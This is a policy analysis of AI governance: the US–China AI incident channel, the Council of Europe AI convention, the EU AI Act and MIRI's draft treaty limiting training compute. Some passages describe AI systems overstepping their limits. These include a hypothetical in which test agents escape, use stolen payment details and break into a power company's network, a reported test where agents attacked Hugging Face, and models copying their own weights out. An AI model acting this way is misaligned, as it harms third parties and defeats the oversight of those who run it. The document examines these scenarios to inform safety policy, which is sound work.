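American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Joe Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their access to technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

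In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The agreement required little of either government, since neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine, and neither can inspect the other's command systems to check. It does not cover AI that advises the person in charge. An officer with five minutes to judge a computer's warning of an attack formally controls the decision but may have little basis for rejecting the warning.

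Under Trump, AI became part of the trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026. Their teams also discussed AI there, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Those talks explain why both governments later referred to the "next" exchange. Bessent told CNBC that he wanted to start work on protocols so that both sides would agree on the main risks. He mentioned runaway agents and non-state actors, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026).

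### What each government announced

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines of both official texts, which are nearly the same.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The two countries have "established" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
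| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The term does not appear in the Chinese text or in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the summary by Xinhua, the official news agency. If the White House uses the term to mean AI in general, as Trump's order does, the two texts cover the same technology. But a government that wanted to keep quiet about a break-in by an ordinary model could argue that the model was not superintelligent.

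The other differences are small. A meeting in October would have fitted the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments said they had agreed to set up the channel, so it did not yet exist in September.

Each text is one government's account of what the two agreed. Neither government appears to have published a signed joint document, and neither text contains the usual signs of a treaty, such as provisions on entry into force. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the Chinese statement as one page long and "light on details". The statement also covered trade and military matters, including a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the armed forces.

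Neither government defined an incident. The term could cover an escaped AI agent, a stolen model, a cyberattack by criminals using AI, or a wrong answer from an AI system that nearly starts a conflict. Open models make the definition harder. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital, the Chinese developer may not know, and it is unclear whether China should report anything. The texts also do not specify who sends a report, how quickly, or what the receiving government should do.

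### What happened in November

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, cites a person close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that the two governments left these questions for November because they had run out of time. The commentary sets out an ambitious agenda in which the two sides would agree on grades of risk and on what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one.

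Bessent gave a different list in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. A week after the speech, the governments had still not announced a date or said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

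Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. But the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the dialogue or the channel.

The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. In 2024, both governments' accounts made the same point. In 2026, Bessent described a specific rule, but the Chinese account has only Xi's general remark about human control. "Major" and "involved" also need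 definitions. Eight days later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

The leaders talked about AI in November, but there is no public sign that the next round of the AI dialogue took place. On 24 November, a caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described that round as set for that month. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. By early December, the governments had published neither a definition of an incident nor a reporting procedure.

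### What hotlines did in the Cold War

Some commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a pair of teleprinter links. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link in June 1963. An annex specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment each side would supply. The governments chose written messages, which leave less room for mistranslation than a phone call and give leaders time to think.

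The link proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have concluded that the United States was entering the war, so President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate.

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war, adding rules on when to send a warning. The agreement settles most of the questions the 2026 texts leave open.

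| Question | US–Soviet agreement of 1971 | US–China statements of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What must a government report? | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war; unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, if they create the same risk | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", with no definition |
| How fast? | Immediately | Not specified |
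| By what route? | Mainly the 1963 link | A channel that the two sides have yet to describe |
| What happens next? | The government whose weapon is involved makes every effort to disarm or destroy it | Not specified |

Even the 1971 agreement did not limit any weapon or let anyone inspect one. The first strategic arms agreements set limits eight months later, and each side could check the other's compliance with its own satellites. A hotline gets information to the other side faster, so that side is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. It cannot make a dangerous system safer or let the receiving government check whether a message is true.

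A government can also decline to answer. The United States and China set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, but China refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence chiefs after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

A misreading involving AI may already have nearly caused a confrontation. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), CNN reported in September that an American military analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship during the war with Iran. The resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. US forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment. Huxiu suggests that this episode prompted the incident channel, but its main evidence is that the CNN story appeared two days before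 the New York talks.

A hotline might not have helped in that case. The Americans believed the report, so they had no reason to warn China about an AI error. If they had asked what was on board, they would have had to decide whether to believe the answer. The senior analyst's second look was a better safeguard.

### An invented incident, step by step

Suppose an American company is testing a group of AI agents on a Friday evening. The agents escape, rent servers in Singapore with stolen payment details, and break into a Guangdong power company's network to use its computers. They damage nothing. The developer notices six hours later.

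Before the US government can warn China, the developer has to tell the US government. The September texts don't require companies to do this, so any such duty would have to come from American law. California's SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, and this incident might not qualify, since nobody was hurt. The company might call federal officials anyway, or it might wait until its lawyers had reviewed the incident.

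If an American official does hear of the escape and wants to warn China, the agreement helps because both governments have accepted in principle that they should be able to discuss such incidents. A warning would therefore not look like an extraordinary confession. But the agreement contains no guidance on whether a harmless break-in is serious enough to report.

The official also needs somebody to call. Bessent has led the work on the American side, but a finance ministry is not an obvious choice to handle an attack on a power grid at the weekend. According to Huxiu, China had not clearly named an office to take the calls as of late September. A working channel would need technical staff on duty day and night in both capitals.

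A message such as "Some of our agents have escaped" would calm people down but would not help the power company's engineers, who need the server addresses and the stolen passwords. Those details might reveal a weakness that Chinese hackers could use elsewhere. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

The texts give no guidance beyond that point. China might disconnect the power company, ask Singapore to shut down the servers, or attack the developer's computers. Singapore is not part of the arrangement and might not hear about the agents from either government. EconoTimes reported that Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

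A rough calculation shows how much a warning could help. Suppose Chinese officials initially think a break-in is equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate attack. They expect the United States to send a warning after 80% of accidents and to send a false warning as cover in 20% of attacks. Receiving a warning would lower their estimate of the chance that the break-in was deliberate from 50% to 20%, while receiving none would raise it to 80%.

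Once a channel exists, silence therefore becomes suspicious. That is useful if Washington hears about most accidents. But if a developer hasn't told American officials about an accident, they won't send a warning, and Chinese officials may wrongly conclude that they are under attack. An incident channel works much better if each country also requires its own companies to report accidents quickly.

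### What the executives received

Two days before Xi's visit ended, Amodei asked at the Security Council for notification of incidents that matter for global security. The channel comes closest to meeting this request, at least between two countries. It also partly meets Altman's request for secure ways to share information about threats and for fast incident reports, but not his request for a common method of classifying them. It also lacks Bengio's common definition and the compulsory sharing of agent traces that Delangue wanted.

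If the exchange on testing that Bessent described takes place, it could be a first step towards common standards for evaluating models. Abiri suggests going further and discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government has agreed to slow development, let evaluators from the other country examine its models, or verify anything. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards during the September visit while Trump resisted curbs on AI.

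### Chips and a deeper agreement

US export controls limit which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. In November, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy with a licence was the H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls. The new measures also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. He Lifeng had already expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions in a call on 6 November (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026)).

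In September the negotiators kept chip controls separate from the incident channel. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the controls were not on the agenda, according to Huxiu. This probably made the channel easier to agree on, since neither side had to give anything up for it. The Cold War offers some support for this approach, because the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the arms talks of the early 1970s.

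But a limit on frontier training would be harder to separate from chip export controls. Salib expects China to refuse any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and a training limit combined with strict export controls might do that. The first strategic arms agreements let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States, partly to balance American advantages in other weapons.

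Verifying a training limit would create another difficulty, because inspectors would need to know where each country's chips are and who uses them, and the Commerce Department could use that information to find smuggled chips. Incident reports could also expose trade violations. If China disclosed that an escaped agent had been running on 20,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia, American experts could look for it there, but American regulators would also know which data centre to investigate. China would have more reason to be open if the two governments agreed not to use safety reports to enforce trade rules.

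The United States could instead offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but this would work only if China wanted what was on offer. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chips. The United States might therefore have to offer better chips or manufacturing equipment, which would give up more of its lead. In July, Asia Times (2026) described a consensus in China that further restrictions would only push its companies towards self-sufficiency. If so, the controls will become less useful in bargaining each year, although Bessent thinks the Chinese chip industry is probably many years behind.

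The order of concessions also matters, because China could stop admitting inspectors at any time, while the United States can't take back chips it has delivered. American negotiators could reduce this risk by licensing chips in small batches, each after a successful round of inspections. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs and the trade truce are likely to take up much of their time.

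## The Council of Europe's AI convention

Unlike the US–China statements of September 2026, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI has the usual features of a treaty, including rules on ratification, entry into force and withdrawal. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024 and calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

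The convention was written mostly to address AI that discriminates, invades privacy or undermines elections, rather than the executives' main worry. The text never mentions superintelligence or loss of control. It had not entered into force by early December 2026.

### What a party must do

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit, and the system wrongly rejects a disabled applicant. The treaty text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), gives the state several duties in such a case:

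- **Risk and impact assessment (Article 16).** The state must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use.
- **Remedies (Article 14).** The applicant must be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to a competent authority.
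- **Oversight (Article 26).** An independent and impartial body must oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources to do so effectively.

Most of the convention's duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state may already meet many of them through existing laws. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), a state may also use guidance that is not legally binding, and the convention creates no new human rights.

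Article 16 also requires each party to assess whether it needs to ban or suspend certain uses of AI. But each party decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights, and whether a ban is the right response. The clause concerns uses of AI, so it doesn't clearly cover a limit on training.

Once the convention is in force, representatives of the parties will meet as the Conference of the Parties. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and then periodically. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, propose amendments and help settle disputes. Its recommendations are not binding, although parties should consider them in good faith. The Conference has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties.

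### How each party covers private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a city's benefit system. For all other private companies, a party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's main principles and duties to these companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

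*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on overheid.nl, lists declarations by three signatories as of late October 2026. Norway chose to apply the convention's duties to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

The explanatory report allows those other measures to be voluntary. If the United States ratified the convention, it could therefore try to present the White House accord as part of its compliance. Other parties might object that the accord contains little about human rights, but the lack of a law enforcing it would not be a sufficient objection on its own.

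Early drafts were stricter and applied to AI activities whether "public or private actors" carried them out (Stoyanova, 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The negotiators removed this wording in a draft of July 2023, along with specific rights such as a right to human review. Civil society groups blamed the involvement of states such as the United States for weakening the safeguards. This claim is hard to check because the Council of Europe keeps the negotiating positions confidential.

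Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart in practice, since both let a state decide what it will require of companies. The convention allows states only one reservation, which concerns the division of powers in federal states. This limit constrains governments less than it appears to, because one that wants to go easy on its AI companies can use the flexibility in either option and has little need for another reservation.

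### What the convention excludes

The convention does not cover national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still comply with other international law, including human rights law. According to the explanatory report, the convention still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses.

The exclusion for research and development matters more for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to work on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of the danger that the executives describe would arise before a company releases the system.

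Article 25 requires the parties to exchange relevant information, "as appropriate", about AI risks that could significantly affect human rights, including risks that have arisen in research. This is the convention's closest provision to the incident reporting that executives requested at the Security Council. But it sets no deadline, and governments can share only the information they have.

### Who has signed and who has ratified

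Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. A three-month waiting period follows, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the next month. For example, if the last required ratification came on 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

On 23 October 2026, overheid.nl listed 21 signatories to the convention but only one ratification, by the EU. Even if four more signatories had ratified it the next day, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

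| | Position | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Signed in September 2024, ratified in May 2026 | Will be bound once the convention is in force |
| United Kingdom | Signed in September 2024, had not ratified by late October 2026 | Not yet bound by the convention's duties |
| United States | Signed in September 2024, had not ratified by late October 2026 | Not yet bound by the convention's duties |
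| China | Has not signed and took no part in the negotiations | Can join only by invitation, after entry into force |

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU counts towards the five ratifications required, but not towards the three required from Council of Europe member states, because it is not a member. None of the EU's 27 countries had signed separately.

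The British government seems in no hurry to ratify. When a member of the House of Lords asked in June 2026 when it would, the minister gave no date, but called the convention "flexible" and stressed that states have broad discretion over how to apply it, including by regulating sector by sector (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If that discretion means Britain could comply with few changes, the burden of complying does not explain the delay very well.

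The United States signed the convention under President Biden. President Trump rejects global AI governance, so ratification is unlikely for now, although a later president could still pursue it.

China could not join the convention quickly because it did not help negotiate it. The Council of Europe can invite such countries only after the convention is in force, and only if every party agrees. China also may not want to join, because the parties must protect judicial independence, the separation of powers and fair access to public debate.

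The convention could also enter into force without binding any country outside the EU that matters much for frontier AI. Ratification by Andorra, San Marino, Liechtenstein and Uruguay would be enough.

### A dangerous frontier model under the convention

Suppose the convention is in force, Britain has ratified it, and a London company is training a model that its engineers fear they will not be able to control. Whether the convention covers this work depends on what the company does with the model.

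| What the company does | Does the convention cover it? |
|---|---|
| Trains the model on isolated computers | Probably not, because this is research and development |
| Tests AI agents that could reach the internet | Yes, if the test could interfere with human rights |
| Uses the model internally to build its successor | Unclear, because the text does not say whether internal use makes a system "available for use" |
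| Sells the model to the public | Yes, if it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Supplies the model to the army for combat | No |

The convention would probably cover a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, since agents that break into outside systems can expose personal data. A test is covered if it has the potential to interfere with human rights, even if it causes no harm. But somebody has to recognise that potential before the test, and OpenAI had thought its agents could not reach the internet.

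Loss of control also fits the convention's idea of a risk. An AI system that killed people would threaten their right to life, and the treaty requires stronger measures against more severe and more probable harms. The explanatory report even suggests built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself", though it suggests them for systems that make or inform decisions about people's rights, and only where appropriate.

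If the convention does apply, the British government must address the risk, but it could do so by asking the company to follow a voluntary code, which the company could ignore without breaking any law. If Parliament instead required a licence for dangerous training runs, a British regulator could stop the company, but the regulator's power would come from the British statute.

Nobody outside Britain could stop the training either. If Norway thought Britain was doing too little, the two governments would have to negotiate or choose another peaceful way to settle the dispute. The Conference could recommend a stricter approach. Neither Norway nor the Conference could inspect the company's computers, and the convention does not require Britain to go before a court.

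The European Court of Human Rights offers another possible route. It rules on a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe. In 2004 the court found that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to address a known risk of a methane explosion at a rubbish tip. People harmed by a badly regulated AI system might bring a similar case, and Stoyanova argues that the AI convention's principles could guide how human rights standards develop. But such cases usually take years and come after the harm, so they protect poorly against an irreversible disaster.

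The British government could cite the convention to support restricting frontier training, but it could probably also claim to comply already without any such restrictions. If the same company were in California or Beijing, its government would owe none of these duties, because the United States has signed but not ratified the convention and China has not joined.

### Whether later protocols could make it stronger

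When the treaty was signed, commentators complained that it lacked enforcement mechanisms and created loopholes (Computer Weekly, *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*). Of the three measures of legal strength, obligation will be high once the treaty is in force, but precision is mostly low and delegation is low. A party can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and the withdrawal takes effect within about four months.

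The drafters deliberately chose a loose text. According to Stoyanova, the committee that studied the options thought detailed rules might be premature, discourage states from joining and obstruct innovation. A framework convention sets out general principles and leaves the details to later agreements, often called protocols. The preamble to the AI convention explicitly allows for such agreements.

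Protocols can make a large difference, as the Montreal Protocol did for the ozone layer. But not every framework convention gets one, and a protocol can leave out important countries. The Council of Europe's framework convention on national minorities has been in force since 1998 and has no protocol. The UN's 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which set binding emission targets for developed countries only. The United States never ratified it, and China joined without a target.

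A protocol is also easier to add than an amendment. An amendment to the AI convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one reluctant government could block it. Negotiators could write an additional protocol that binds only the states that join it. Those states could, for example, agree to report escaped AI agents to one another within 24 hours.

This would be a useful agreement, but a limit on frontier training would need both the United States and China. The Council of Europe's record on cybercrime suggests that getting both would be hard. Its 2001 cybercrime convention attracted more than seventy parties, including the United States, Canada and Japan. China and Russia did not join, and Russia led a push for a separate UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024. Military AI would be another obstacle, since the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes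 national defence from its work.

The reply to the critics is therefore right about framework treaties in general but less convincing about this one. The ozone convention was a good base partly because the main producers of the harmful chemicals joined it. The AI convention could become a base for stronger rules among European states and some of their allies, but governments that want to limit the race between the United States and China would probably do better to start with a new treaty.

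### The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models

The EU already has binding rules that apply directly to AI companies. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could reach that figure in 100 days with about 2,900 chips of the kind in the earlier example, a hundredth of the number needed for 10²⁷ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute if they are similarly capable.

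A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that they must always assess. The other three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code also gives companies five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. These provisions are much more precise than anything in the Council of Europe's convention.

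| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. That might not deter a developer that expects to gain far more by launching a model early. But the Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, which could cost much more.

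The Act applies equally to American and Chinese companies that sell their models in the EU, so a careful developer has some protection from less careful competitors there, but much less elsewhere. A company that trains a model only for its own use outside Europe can generally avoid the Act.

The EU made the AI Act alone, so it isn't an agreement between rival powers either. The United States and China have promised each other nothing under it. The Act doesn't limit how capable a model may become, and it excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The American and Chinese governments could both race to build a superintelligence for their armed forces without violating it.

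## A draft treaty on superintelligence and how it would be checked

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's convention limits how capable an AI system may become. The most detailed draft of an agreement that would set such a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen treaty articles, each with a commentary. It is a private proposal with no legal force.

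The draft treaty would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models. It revises *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text that relied more on a central international authority. A later version of the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, gives the same limits as the 2025 text. MIRI does not appear to have published a newer draft by late November.

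### Who would decide

The United States and China would form the agreement's Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how their owners use them and revise the technical limits, subject to a veto by either country. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval.

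Other countries could join, and the Council could admit new members. But a country without a seat would have no vote, even on amendments to the treaty. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can keep up with the technology. France or India might still hesitate to put its data centres under rules that two other countries can rewrite.

Any party could request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this veto by giving both countries everything the technical body learns and having each run its own checks.

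### The limits on training and on chips

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the working rules are based on computing power. The draft measures chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
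| | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance declaration, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and only techniques on an approved list |
| | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping chips together or networked | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in a registered and monitored facility |

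The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Developers had already exceeded it by 2025; the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. MIRI chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would take, and it admits that even 10²⁴ is a gamble.

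The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable. Suppose someone runs 16 H100s without registering them and achieves 40% of their top speed:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.56 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

At the same speed, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 18 days. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, about a week for this run and two years for the larger one, because they assume 50% utilization and lower-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chip's speed.

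If the treaty limited only training, the owner of 10,000 hidden H100s could finish a prohibited run in three days, probably before anyone noticed. A limit on chips alone would let inspectors watch every large data centre but give them no grounds to stop a training run. Under both limits, a developer must either use so few chips that a prohibited run takes years or use enough to be inspected. Someone with 16 chips could still pass 10²² FLOP unnoticed within weeks. MIRI accepts this because models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless.

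The timetable for finding existing chips follows the same logic. These are Scher and colleagues' own figures, with their faster assumptions:

| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for bringing it under monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100s | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | Year 2 |

The authorities would aim to find each cluster at about the time it could complete a prohibited run. For the smallest clusters, the target is two years, which is looser than the 120 days that Article V of the draft gives states to register all of them. Even that may be optimistic, since MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 are probably too small to monitor reliably.

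### How better algorithms erode both limits

Estimates of how fast better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability vary widely. Scher and colleagues use an older figure of a threefold reduction each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

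The next table shows how long 16 unregistered H100s at 40% utilization would take to train a model as capable as one that requires 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement begins.

| Years of further progress | If the computing needed falls 3× a year | If it falls 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 20 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 7 months | 18 days |
| 3 | 2 months | 2 days |

If progress were tenfold a year, then after two years a developer could match today's prohibited model with 10²² FLOP, the most that the draft allows without approval, and neither limit would stop it. The technical body could lower the limits, but even if progress were only threefold a year, it would have to cut the chip limit from 16 H100s to less than one within three years, and inspectors would soon afterwards have to monitor home computers.

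The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would class each restricted topic as controlled or prohibited. Researchers would have to let the body review controlled work, and parties could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

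Epoch AI notes that much of the recent progress may come from better training data, which a ban covering only algorithms would miss. It also notes that some improvements save much more computing in large training runs than in small ones. If those improvements account for most of the gains, a cap on training would itself slow progress, and the table is too pessimistic.

A developer can also get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) compared models on a test of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP could match those trained with ten times as much, but only by producing about 14 times as much text (1.6 million tokens, or pieces of words, against 111,000). The gains eventually levelled off, so longer reasoning weakens a training limit without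 making it useless. Ruiloba Portilla was less reassuring about a second possibility, that developers use long-running models to write high-quality training data for better ones. Public data can't show whether they do, but the cost of producing such data is falling quickly.

Existing models pose a more basic problem for the draft. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running these models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors mainly needed to watch for training. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI systems had become much better at building their successors. If that is right, inspectors would also have to check whether permitted models are doing prohibited research. Scher and colleagues warn that this is much harder than detecting training and may become impossible as models improve.

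### Breaches, outsiders and withdrawal

A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. Because the Council would act by consensus, either the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself.

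Article XII backs up these steps with what the draft calls "Protective Actions". If there were credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, a party could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the facility. It would have to limit harm to civilians, explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was over. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

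This would also apply to countries outside the agreement, which is legally doubtful. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it, and the UN Charter prevails over other treaties. The draft cites the Charter's right of self-defence, but that right arises "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that training a model is an armed attack. The danger of escalation may matter more than the law, because an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, would be an attack by one nuclear power on another.

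Parties would also normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stayed out, although those countries could still rent computing power in monitored data centres. The restriction gives most countries a good reason to join. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, needs a special arrangement because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

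A party could withdraw with a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for such a strict condition. A state that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, so the condition would depend on the threat of force in Article XII.

### How the parties would check on each other

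In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues observe that the political chances of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can check compliance. States also need to do this without giving away secrets. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes the goal as confirming claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it, without compromising its security or its owner's proprietary information.

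| Method | What it can show | How ready it is | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Where chips are and who owns them | Ready for large clusters, doubtful below about 1,000 chips | Customers, purchases and sensitive sites |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the chips are there and whether they are training a model | Counting is ready, but reliable checks on use are still in development | Model weights, private data and military work |
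| On-chip reporting | A chip's location and type of work, from a distance | Probably years away for use between rival states | Anything that a flaw in the reporting system lets out |
| Intelligence | Large sites that a state has not declared | In use for decades | The sources and methods of the state that collected it |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden research, secret projects and intentions | Usable now, given legal protection | Whatever else the person knows |

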